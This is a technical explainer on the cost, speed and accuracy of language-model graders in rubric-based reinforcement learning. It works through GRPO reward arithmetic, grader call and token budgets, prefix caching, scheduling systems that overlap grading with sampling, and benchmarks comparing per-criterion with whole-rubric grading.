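# Choosing graders for rubric-based reinforcement learning: cost, speed and the quality of the trained model

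## How a rubric reward is computed and what it costs

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a few lines of code can compute the score by comparing the final number with the known one or by running tests. Code can't score a medical explanation or a research summary this way, because many different answers are acceptable and most real answers are partly right. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a second language model scores these answers against a written checklist.

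The *policy* is the model in training, and a *rollout* is a complete answer it produces during training. The *rubric* is the checklist, and a *criterion* is one weighted item on it. The *grader*, also called a "judge" or "verifier" in papers, is the second model, which decides whether a rollout meets a criterion.

### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print a typical training question. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning too much acid in the blood. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the whole deficit at once is risky, and the reference answer recommends about 150. Their rubric has seven criteria. Three of them are enough to show the mechanism:

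- The answer applies the formula correctly (essential).
- It recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours (essential).
- It explains that the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, to avoid overcorrection (important).

For their runs with explicit weights, Gunjal and colleagues turned such labels into numbers: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a "pitfall", a common mistake that the answer should avoid. The reward is then the share of the total weight that the rollout earns:

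r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The verdict cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between rubrics with, for example, three and twenty criteria.

Suppose the policy answers the bicarbonate question four times. The first rollout meets all three criteria and scores 2.7/2.7 = 1. The second applies the formula and explains partial correction but gives the wrong dose, so it scores 1.7/2.7 = 0.63. The third computes 780 and stops there, scoring 1.0/2.7 = 0.37. The fourth meets none of the criteria and scores 0. A program that checked only the final dose would have scored the last three alike, whereas the rubric ranks them and the policy learns from that ranking.

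Some systems also allow partial credit within a criterion. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), the grader can award any amount between zero and each criterion's full weight. The reward is still the sum of these amounts divided by the total weight.

### From rewards to an update

Most of the work on rubric rewards trains the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. Older methods train a separate model to predict how much reward a prompt should yield. GRPO does without it. The policy answers each prompt several times, and the rollouts for one prompt, called a *group*, serve as one another's yardstick. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

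Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The four bicarbonate answers have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.365, so their advantages are about +1.37, +0.35, −0.35 and −1.37. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the first two answers and lowers the probability of those in the other two.

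GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt than other methods because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other rollouts for the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Each sample has to be graded, so choosing GRPO raises the cost of grading.

According to the same textbook, dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages in groups where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, because the rewards in those groups have a small spread. If seven of eight rollouts earn the same reward and one earns less, the lower-scoring rollout has an advantage of −2.65 whether it missed one optional criterion or the entire rubric. If all eight earn the same reward, the spread is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

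Bhattarai and colleagues use a small variant in which each rollout's baseline is the mean of the *other* rollouts in its group. For a group of G rollouts, this multiplies every advantage by G/(G − 1), an increase of about 3% for their groups of 32, and doesn't change the ranking.

### Where the method came from

Grading by rubric developed gradually. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how prompts for language-model graders became more specific until some benchmarks had a separate checklist for every question. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) moved the checklists from evaluation into training. Gunjal and colleagues present this as a generalization of the older practice of rewarding correct answers, because a mathematics problem with a known answer can be treated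 as a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Their best variant improved on a grader that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. About a year later, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) sorted nineteen methods into a taxonomy, though some are older techniques that the survey reinterprets.

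*Rubrics as Rewards* also set out the two grading methods that most later work uses. Under "explicit aggregation", the grader judges each criterion in a separate *single-criterion call*, and the formula above combines the verdicts. Under "implicit aggregation", the grader receives the full rubric in one *whole-rubric call* and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Bhattarai and colleagues use a version in between, in which one whole-rubric call returns a separate score for each criterion. The two kinds of whole-rubric call differ considerably in cost because one returns a single number and the other a full set of verdicts.

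### Counting the calls

Bhattarai and colleagues point out that a team pays for writing the rubrics once but pays for grading at every training step, so they wrote their rubrics with a 120-billion-parameter model and graded with a 20-billion-parameter one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also attribute the expense to repeated grading, often by commercial services or local models with at least 7 billion parameters.

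The count for one training step is a multiplication:

single-criterion calls = prompts × rollouts per prompt × criteria per rubric

whole-rubric calls = prompts × rollouts per prompt

The number of rollouts graded per step varies across published runs. *EvoLM* (2026), which trains one model both to write rubrics and to answer prompts, uses 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per step. Bhattarai and colleagues use 64 prompts with 32 rollouts each, which takes 2,048 grader calls because each call covers the whole rubric. Their rubrics have 5 to 10 criteria, so a separate call for each criterion would have required 10,240 to 20,480 calls. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains a research agent, uses 256 calls to score 8 rollouts for each of 32 questions, plus 32 more because the grader writes new rubrics during training.

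The number of grader calls is harder to work out for the original *Rubrics as Rewards* setup because its batch size of 96 could refer to rollouts or prompts. Training runs for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. Explicit aggregation therefore takes 216,000 calls if each batch is 96 rollouts, or about 3.5 million if it is 96 prompts. Anyone estimating a budget from a published configuration should first check what the batch size refers to.

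The number of grading requests is proportional to the number of criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) cut requests by 49% by grading half of the criteria.

Real runs usually need more calls than the formula gives. Some systems, including *EvoLM*, discard groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward, since those groups carry no signal, and sample again until the batch is full. The grader has to score a group to reveal a tie, so if one group in five were tied, a run would grade 80 groups to fill a batch of 64, a quarter more than the formula gives. Retries after malformed replies and periodic checks on held-out prompts add more calls. Some methods also need more calls by design. RLCER, one of the competing methods in *EvoLM*'s comparison, writes a rubric for every rollout and makes N² grader calls for N rollouts, which is 64 calls per prompt when N is 8.

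### Tokens, prices and operations

The cost of a grader call depends on how many input and output tokens it uses. Calls differ in length, so the number of calls is a poor guide to cost. The input consists of the grader's instructions, the prompt, the rollout and one or more criteria. The output consists of the verdict, any justification and, in models that reason before they answer, the reasoning.

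A team that rents its grader through an API, a paid online service, pays separate prices for input and output tokens. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives list prices from autumn 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap tier, costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 and $0.60, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75. Across these and the more expensive tiers, an output token costs three to six times as much as an input token, partly because a model can process all its input in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time.

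A team that runs the grader on its own hardware must supply the computation itself, which is usually estimated with an approximation from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Processing one token, called the forward pass, takes about 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N, because the backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The approximation ignores a term that grows with the length of the text. This term is small when the model's internal width is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in context, as it easily is for a grading prompt of a thousand tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N includes only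 the active ones.

In GRPO, generating a rollout takes 2N FLOPs per token and training on it takes 6N, for a total of 8N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this sum, and raises it to 10N when the run also evaluates each rollout under a frozen copy of the original model, a common way to keep the policy from drifting too far. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also uses 2N and 6N but counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens.

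The grader reads and writes text but is not trained, so it uses 2N FLOPs per token, while the policy uses 8N. However, the grader reads the same answer repeatedly, which can offset this saving.

### An illustrative run

The following run is invented. Its numbers are round, but they stay close to the published configurations above.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Prompts per step | 64 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 8 |
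| Criteria per rubric | 8 |
| Training steps | 300 |
| Length of one rollout | 600 tokens |
| Grader instructions and question | 300 tokens |
| Text of one criterion | 100 input tokens |
| One verdict with a short justification | 100 output tokens |
| Policy | 4 billion parameters (4B) |
| Grader | 8 billion parameters (8B) |

Each step produces 64 × 8 = 512 rollouts, and the whole run produces 153,600. If each call grades one criterion, the grader receives 512 × 8 = 4,096 requests per step and 1,228,800 over the run. Grading the whole rubric in one call would reduce the total to 153,600 requests, one per rollout.

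A single-criterion call has 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The question, answer and instructions take up 900 of the input tokens and are the same for all eight calls about one rollout. The criterion takes up the other 100. The whole run uses 1.23 billion input tokens and 123 million output tokens. The 8B grader needs 2 × 8 billion operations per token, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹ in total.

The policy writes 153,600 × 600 = 92 million tokens. At 8 × 4 billion operations per token, generating them and training on them takes 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. So the grader uses about 7.3 times as much computation as the policy.

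Its size explains only part of this. A grader with as many parameters as the policy would still use 3.7 times as much, because it reads each 600-token answer eight times, with 300 tokens of question and instructions each time. The ratio for any run of this type is

2 × N(grader) × criteria × tokens per call / (8 × N(policy) × tokens per rollout)

and it moves a lot with the assumptions. A 32B grader would need 29 times the policy's computation. A 1.7B grader, the size that both *EvoLM* and Xie and colleagues used, would need about 1.6 times. Adding the frozen copy of the policy lowers the ratio for the 8B grader from 7.3 to 5.9. Counting the prompt's tokens on the policy's side could raise the policy's total by at most half.

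The balance of computation between the policy and the grader shifts most when the policy reasons at length before it answers. If the policy generated 6,000 tokens of reasoning before each 600-token answer, and the grader received only the answer, the policy's computation would grow elevenfold and the grader would need two thirds as much as the policy. Grading takes the largest share of computation when answers are short, rubrics are long and the grader is large.

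### Prefix caching

Most of the grader's work in the illustrative run is repeated, and serving software can avoid much of the repetition. When a language model reads text, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it, so two requests that open with the same 900 tokens produce identical vectors for those tokens. With *prefix caching*, the software stores these vectors after the first request and reuses them for later requests that open the same way.

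The technique suits rubric grading unusually well. *SGLang* (2023) introduced one of the main open systems for serving language models. Its running example is a grading program that feeds an essay to a model once and then branches into parallel judgments of the essay's clarity, originality and evidence. SGLang keeps earlier requests in a tree, looks up the longest opening that a new request shares with them, and computes only the remainder. When memory runs short, it drops the entries that have gone unused the longest.

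With caching, the grader in the illustrative run processes the shared 900 tokens once per rollout. The eight criteria and their verdicts add 8 × 200 = 1,600 tokens, so the total per rollout falls from 8,800 to 2,500. The computation for grading the run falls from 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to 6.1 × 10¹⁸, which is about 2.1 times the policy's computation.

| Arrangement (8B grader) | Calls | Input tokens processed | Output tokens | Operations | Relative to the 4B policy |
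|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-criterion, no caching | 1,228,800 | 1,229 million | 123 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3 |
| Single-criterion, prefix caching | 1,228,800 | 261 million | 123 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 |
| Whole-rubric, one verdict per criterion | 153,600 | 261 million | 123 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 |

The 300 tokens of instructions and question are the same for all eight rollouts in a group. If they come first in the request, the grader can reuse them across the group too, which saves a little more and brings the ratio to about 1.9.

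All of this depends on the criterion coming last in the prompt. If it comes between the question and the answer, the answer is no longer part of the opening that the prompts share, and the grader must process it again for each criterion. Even if everything else were reused perfectly, the ratio would then be 4.8.

The details of the software matter less. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) compares the two most common open systems and explains that SGLang matches openings token by token, while vLLM matches them in blocks of 16. vLLM would still reuse 896 of the 900 tokens here. Routing requests well matters more because each copy of the grader normally keeps its own cache. A large run may have many copies (*EvoLM* has 16), so requests about the same rollout should reach the same copy at about the same time.

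Caching also saves memory. According to calculations in the same comparison, one small graphics processor holding an 8B model has room for at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens if each request stores its own vectors, and 139 if they all share the first 90% of their text.

According to the documentation for vLLM's *automatic prefix caching*, the feature shortens input processing but does not change the time needed to generate new tokens. In the illustrative run, output tokens make up 9% of all the tokens the grader processes without caching and 32% with it.

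### Why fewer calls save less than they seem to

Grading the whole rubric in one call also avoids processing the shared tokens repeatedly. The grader reads the 900 shared tokens once, then all eight criteria, and writes eight verdicts. This takes 1,700 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The total of 2,500 is the same as for cached single-criterion calls, so the last two rows of the table match.

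In money the effect is smaller than the drop in calls would suggest. The number of calls falls by a factor of eight. Input tokens fall by a factor of 4.7, because the grader still has to read every criterion. Output tokens do not fall at all, and they are the expensive kind. At the list prices that Rao and Callison-Burch give, with no discount for caching, the illustrative run would cost:

| Grader | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,228,800 single-criterion calls | 153,600 whole-rubric calls | Factor saved |
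|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 / $0.60 | $258 | $113 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $393 | $200 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.66 / $1.98 | $1,054 | $416 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1,382 | $657 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 / $12.00 | $3,932 | $1,997 | 2.0 |

Making one-eighth as many calls roughly halves the bill. The saving is larger if a single call grades the whole rubric and returns one overall rating, as in the implicit variant of *Rubrics as Rewards*. Output would fall from 800 to 100 tokens per rollout and Luna's bill would be about $71, but the team would no longer know which criteria a rollout had met.

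These sums are modest, and a small experiment can cost far less. *Autorubric* (2026), the paper on the grading framework that Rao and Callison-Burch used, reports a grading cost of about $12 for a 50-step demonstration with 7.4 criteria per prompt. But the table assumes 100 output tokens per verdict, and graders that reason before answering can exceed that. On the seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's test sets with graded scales, Luna used about 90 reasoning tokens per verdict, Gemini 3.8 Flash about 680 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 800, calculated from their reported totals. Over all nine test sets, single-criterion calls cost $0.37 per thousand verdicts with Luna and $4.11 with Gemini. At those rates, the illustrative run would cost about $455 with Luna, close to its estimate in the table, and about $5,050 with Gemini, well over three times its estimate. The comparison is rough because their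 texts differed in length from those assumed here, but a budget that leaves out reasoning tokens can be far too low.

Reasoning also reduces the savings from whole-rubric calls. If Gemini used 700 extra tokens on each criterion in both formats, the run would cost $4,608 with single-criterion calls and $3,882 with whole-rubric calls, a saving of 16%. Only measurement can show whether a grader writes as much per criterion when it sees all the criteria together.

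Discounts for cached input can close the gap in cost between single-criterion and whole-rubric calls. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million cached tokens, a fiftieth of its normal input price. If all the repeated text in the run qualified, single-criterion calls to V4.1 Flash would cost about $116, against $113 for whole-rubric calls. But a customer cannot count on the discount. *GraniKV* (2026) notes that Anthropic's service caches a shared opening only if it has at least 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and the 900 tokens of the illustrative run would fall short. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini reported none of the input in their single-criterion calls as cached. The order of the text may have contributed. Their description of the prompt lists the criterion before the answer, and prompts in that order share little of their opening beyond the grader's instructions.

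## How grading affects the speed of a training run

How long a training run takes depends on the number of operations the grader performs, counted in the previous section, but also on how many GPUs share the work and what the rest of the system does while the grader runs. Models process input tokens faster than they generate output tokens, so a grader that mostly processes input can perform more operations than the policy and still finish sooner.

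### Grading after sampling or during it

A training step has three stages. The policy samples the rollouts, the grader scores them, and the update changes the policy's parameters. If grading starts only when every rollout is complete, the three times add up:

step time = sampling + grading + update

But the grader needs only one finished rollout and its rubric to start work. It can score early rollouts while the policy is still writing the others, and then only the grading left over at the end adds delay:

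step time = sampling + grading left after the last rollout + update

VeRL-Omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* (2026), a guide to a library for training image and video models, describes this arrangement. The update still waits for the full batch of scores, so the policy learns from the same data as before.

Suppose that sampling takes 120 s, grading 60 s and the update 60 s, and that the grader has its own hardware.

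| Arrangement | Sampling | Grading that adds delay | Update | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading after sampling | 120 s | 60 s | 60 s | 240 s |
| Grader ten times faster, after sampling | 120 s | 6 s | 60 s | 186 s |
| Original grader, overlapped, 5 s left at the end | 120 s | 5 s | 60 s | 185 s |

Overlapping grading with sampling saves as much time as a grader ten times faster, and it leaves the verdicts unchanged. A faster grader can then save at most the remaining 5 s, less than 3% of the step. Even without overlap, a faster grader has a limited effect because sampling and the update still take the same time. In one run described later, cutting grader time by a factor of 10.7 shortened training by a factor of only 1.26.

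### How much of a step is grading?

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed the three stages for a 14B policy on 32 GPUs, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens and no overlap between stages. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the speed-up if grading took no time.

| Task | Sampling | Grading | Update | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, checked by rules | 72% | 5% | 23% | 1.05 |
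| Code, checked by running it | 66% | 13% | 21% | 1.15 |
| Answers scored by a 7B language model | 71% | 7% | 22% | 1.08 |

Sampling is slow because a few long answers hold up the whole batch. Three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. GPUs that had finished their short answers sat idle until the long ones were done.

RollPacker reduces this waiting with "tail batching". In most steps it starts 25% more prompts than it needs, with 25% more rollouts per prompt, and keeps the ones that finish first. It saves the slow prompts for a separate step. On the code task this made training 1.48 times as fast, but it also raised grading's share of the time from 13% to 22%, so the grader's speed matters more as sampling gets faster.

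RollPacker therefore also has a reward scheduler, which sends each rollout for grading as soon as it finishes. On a mixture of mathematics, code and general questions, overlapped grading made training 1.48 times as fast for a 7B policy, 1.35 times for a 14B policy and 1.18 times for a 32B policy. The limit on answer length rose with model size, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so sampling took up more of the step and overlapping saved less. These gains imply that, before the overlap, grading accounted for at least 32%, 26% and 15% of the step's time. Those shares are well above the ones in the table, probably because tail batching had already shortened sampling. The mixture included code execution, so the gains don't measure the effect of language-model graders alone.

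When a policy uses tools, training steps can also include time for starting the environments it works in. In *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an 8B policy was trained on software engineering tasks in isolated test environments. A step without failures took 366 s on average. Generating text took 54% of that, updating the policy 23% and starting the environments 15%, which leaves about 8% for grading and everything else.

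Bhattarai and colleagues report the opposite situation, in which grader calls take up most of the run's elapsed time, though they give no timings. This is plausible because their policy is an 8B model that answers in a single turn, while the 20B grader reads a source passage of up to 50,000 characters along with each answer and rubric. Their published algorithm also samples the whole batch before it starts grading. Overlapping sampling with grading, or using a faster grader, could speed up a run like this much more than one in which the policy reasons for thousands of tokens.

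### When the grader falls behind

Overlap works only if the grader can nearly clear its queue by the time sampling ends. In the example above, it has 60 s of work and 120 s to do it in. With 150 s of work, 30 s would be left over even if the grader were never idle. Work can also be left over in the 60 s case if the rollouts finish late. If half of them finished in the last 10 s of sampling, 30 s of work would arrive in 10 s and at least 20 s would remain. A few very long answers help, because the grader can catch up while the policy finishes them.

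Each training step has to wait for the last rollout to be graded, so the response time of a single grader call sets a minimum delay. A grader that writes 800 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens per second adds 16 s to every step, however many copies of it the team runs. If each call grades only one criterion, sending all the calls for a rollout at once reduces the delay. NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, a toolkit for building training environments, includes an example of a grader that does this.

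Running grader calls in parallel speeds up grading until the server reaches its capacity. Bhattarai and colleagues use 32 grader workers, each handling four rollouts at a time. If all 128 calls run at once, the 2,048 calls in a step would take 16 rounds, or 160 s at 10 s per reply. All the workers call the same server, so doubling their number would halve this time only if the server had spare capacity.

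Paid services also impose rate limits. The illustrative run in the previous section makes 4,096 single-criterion calls per step. Under a limit of 2,000 requests per minute, these would take at least 123 s, slightly longer than the sampling stage in this section's example. The 512 whole-rubric calls would take only 15 s. If the run alternates between sampling and updating, the team can't use the idle minute during the update to catch up, because there are no new rollouts to grade then.

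According to NVIDIA, timeouts during a batch of rollouts usually mean that the grader's server is overloaded. Sending fewer requests at once or adding capacity fixes this. One NeMo Gym grader has a configurable cap on simultaneous calls, set to 64 in the documentation's example. A team can also give the grader its own server or account so that it doesn't share a quota with the policy.

Some grader calls will fail in any large run. If one call in a thousand fails, a step with 4,096 calls has about four failures on average, and 98% of steps have at least one. A failure early in sampling does little harm because the system can repeat the call while the policy is still generating responses, but a failure at the end delays the whole step. If the last call hangs until a 60-second timeout, the step loses more time than it saved by overlapping grading with sampling.

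The trainer can instead stop waiting and assign a score, but this can damage the training signal. Bhattarai and colleagues give a rollout zero when the grader's reply is invalid. In the group of four bicarbonate answers from the previous section, a zero for the best answer would change its advantage from +1.37 to −0.94, so the update would make it less likely. The advantage of the third answer, which stopped at the uncorrected dose, would rise from −0.35 to +0.45.

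NVIDIA recommends distinguishing a failed call to the grader from a reply with no clear verdict. An unclear reply can receive a neutral score, such as 0.5. If the call fails, NeMo Gym can record the rollout in a separate file and leave it out of the averages, so that a server error doesn't count as a bad answer.

### Sharing GPUs or reserving them

In the example, overlap saved 55 s because the grader's own GPUs had been idle during sampling. The gain is less certain when the policy and the grader must split a fixed number of GPUs. Suppose 16 GPUs run all three stages in turn and are fully busy for the whole 240 s. Reserving four of them for grading would leave the total work unchanged, so the step could not finish any sooner. Overlap shortens a step only if it adds hardware or uses GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

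ROLL, an open-source training framework, lets a team assign each model to shared or separate GPUs, and it can grade finished rollouts while sampling continues. In the VeRL-Omni library, a grader without its own GPUs starts only after sampling ends. The library's example reserves one GPU for the grader and four for the policy.

GPUs reserved for grading are often underused. In *RollPacker*, a GPU reserved for a 7B grader was only 22.6% busy, by a standard measure of how many of its processing units are active. In *RollArt*, four GPUs reserved for a 7B grader averaged 7.4%, while the other 28 did the sampling.

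RollPacker instead runs the grader and the policy on the same GPUs at the same time. It uses NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets two programs share a GPU's processing units and made steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing without it. The policy needs most of the GPU's memory for the keys and values of unfinished answers, so RollPacker keeps much of the grader in the computer's main memory and copies its layers to the GPU as needed, while the GPU computes with the layers already there. Multi-Process Service doesn't fully isolate errors, so a fault in one model can affect the other.

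*RollArt* moves the grader to a serverless platform, a shared service that supplies GPUs on demand. Gao and colleagues tested this with three simultaneous training jobs, each with an 8B policy and a 7B grader, on a cluster of 16 GPUs. Eight GPUs handled the updates. The local setup used four of the others for sampling and four for grading, while the serverless setup used all eight for sampling. Sampling time, including overlapped grading, fell from 158 s to 77 s, and utilization of the grader's GPUs rose from 6% to 88%. Sending a rollout to the remote grader added 0.01 s on average and 2.1 s at most.

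Most of the speed-up came from doubling the number of GPUs used for sampling. The serverless platform also supplied GPUs beyond the original sixteen, so the two setups did not use equal hardware. Still, the result shows that an overlapped grader can slow a run without appearing in the timings, because it occupies GPUs that the policy could use.

### DistRS: only one request is urgent

Operators of a shared grading service have to decide how many machines it needs, and demand is uneven. In *DistRS*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a run that trained a model to write CUDA code for NVIDIA GPUs. The run had 50 steps with 2,048 answers each. To score an answer, the service compiled the code on CPUs, which typically took about 50 s, and then ran it for a few seconds on a GPU that did nothing else during the test. Requests ranged from zero to more than 180 per ten seconds, and none arrived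 for about half of each step.

An ordinary online service tries to answer every request quickly. DistRS relies on the fact that a training run doesn't need this. Requests arrive one by one as rollouts finish, but the update can't begin until the whole batch has scores. If rollout i finishes at time rᵢ and stage j of its scoring takes sᵢⱼ, its score can be ready no earlier than

tᵢ = rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The batch can't be ready before T, the largest of these times. The request that determines T is the *critical request*, and it has to start immediately. Every other request can wait in a queue as long as it finishes by T.

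Suppose three rollouts finish after 50, 60 and 300 s, and each takes 55 s to score. The third is critical, and T is 355 s. One worker can score the first rollout from 50 to 105 s, the second from 105 to 160 s and the third from 300 to 355 s. Scoring every rollout without waiting would take two workers, because the first two requests overlap, but the batch would still not be ready until 355 s.

DistRS estimates the times for the next batch from the previous one. This works for arrival times because answer lengths change slowly from step to step. The system simulates the previous batch with different numbers of workers to find the smallest number that keeps the extra delay below a set limit. It does this for each stage in turn, starting with the one whose workers cost the most.

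The running times of individual programs are harder to predict. Some contain infinite loops and stop only at the time limit, which was 120 s for compiling and 60 s for running. DistRS therefore adds workers if a queued request could delay the batch too much by running until its limit. In a test with one training job, this precaution cut the average extra delay from 14.3 s to 2.1 s but required slightly more GPUs.

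When several jobs share the service, a free worker takes the next request from the batch that is due to finish first. In a test with two batches, serving requests in order of arrival needed 1.5 times as many GPUs to keep the delay equally short.

For the main test, Zhu and colleagues replayed the recorded run as six simultaneous jobs. They compared DistRS with a system that gave each job enough machines of its own to avoid any queue.

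| Training setup | Reduction in GPU time | Reduction in CPU time | Average extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and updates on the same GPUs | 3.79× | 1.98× | 0.62 s |
| Sampling and updates on separate GPUs | 3.49× | 2.16× | 0.85 s |

The delays are tiny compared with a step that takes more than 600 s. The savings apply to the scoring service, not the whole training run, and come from both letting requests wait and pooling machines across six jobs. A team with a single job would save only by letting requests wait.

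Zhu and colleagues tested DistRS on code execution, not on language-model graders. Its central idea also applies to those graders, since GRPO still needs the rewards of a whole group before it can compute an advantage. However, the simulation used to choose the number of workers would have to account for load. Each DistRS worker handles one request at a time, so a program's running time doesn't depend on how busy the service is, whereas a language-model server processes many requests together and each one slows down as the load grows. The savings for language-model graders remain unmeasured.

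## Making fewer and shorter grader calls

A team can also cut grading costs without changing the grader or hardware, most commonly by grading several criteria in one call. At list prices, this roughly halved the bill for the illustrative run, and measured bills show a similar saving.

### What whole-rubric calls save

Rao and Callison-Burch graded 1,021 texts in two formats, one call per criterion and one call for the whole rubric. The texts had an average of 4.9 criteria each, so whole-rubric calls cut the number of requests by a factor of 4.9, but the cost fell by much less.

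| Grader | Single-criterion calls | Whole-rubric calls | Ratio | Ratio with no discount for cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (list prices) | $3.12 | $2.00 | 1.56 | 1.83 |

The actual bill for DeepSeek was $4.18 for one run and $3.40 for the other, a ratio of only 1.23. But OpenRouter, which forwarded the requests, sent the two runs to different mixes of providers, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference.

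Most of the gap between 4.9 and these ratios comes from output, because the grader still writes a verdict for every criterion. Output tokens fell by only 29% to 34%, and they make up more than half of each bill. For Luna, output cost fell from $1.04 to $0.69 and input cost from $0.80 to $0.33. Input shrank to a third rather than a fifth because a whole-rubric request carries longer instructions and all the criteria.

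Most of the drop in output came from reasoning. Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens when it graded whole rubrics, and the other two graders used about a third fewer. The saving from grading whole rubrics grows slowly with the length of the rubric. For Gemini, single-criterion calls cost 1.33 times as much as whole-rubric calls on the test set with two criteria per text, and 2.47 times as much on the one with ten.

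The discount for cached input narrowed the gap for Luna and DeepSeek. The discount could have narrowed the gap further, but the criterion came before the answer in each prompt, so Luna's cache covered almost nothing beyond the shared instructions.

### Accuracy with several criteria per call

On the same test sets, whole-rubric calls did not generally reduce accuracy. Only four of the 27 comparisons (three graders on nine test sets) showed a clear difference. Luna and Gemini each became about 6 points more accurate on essays by language learners. Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to lay questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 points on ratings of assistant replies. Only the two gains remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

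Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found a much larger effect. Their benchmark has 3,486 items, each asking whether a response meets one criterion taken from its instructions. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%. On a sample of the items, two graders scored as follows:

| Grader | Explanation before the verdict | Single-criterion calls | Whole-rubric calls |
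|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 82.2% | 70.4% |

The way the benchmark was built probably exaggerates the gap. Four models first graded every whole rubric, and Pan and colleagues kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same models then graded those criteria individually. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the correct label, and these criteria formed the easier part of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its own single-criterion verdicts helped set the labels it was scored against. With explanations, single-criterion calls beat whole-rubric calls on this part by 16 points for GPT-4.1 and by 11 for Qwen2.5-32B, which had no part in the labeling. On the harder part, where two other models settled the labels, the difference was 4 to 5 points for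 both.

Graders also agreed more when they used single-criterion calls with explanations. Three graders scored one model's responses to another benchmark. The share of criteria marked as met ranged across graders from 55% to 80% with whole-rubric calls and no explanations, and from 62% to 74% with single-criterion calls and explanations.

The length of the graded material matters a great deal. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 human verdicts on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and coding trajectories, which average 49,400. A coding trajectory is the complete record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. On a fifth of the benchmark, six graders judged one criterion per call and then several per call.

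On research reports, grading four criteria per call changed the scores by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. Grading three per call did more harm, with changes between −6.5 and +2.3. The effect didn't grow steadily with the number of criteria, and some of the variation is probably noise. On coding trajectories, every grader lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call and 31 with four. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two and 35 with five.

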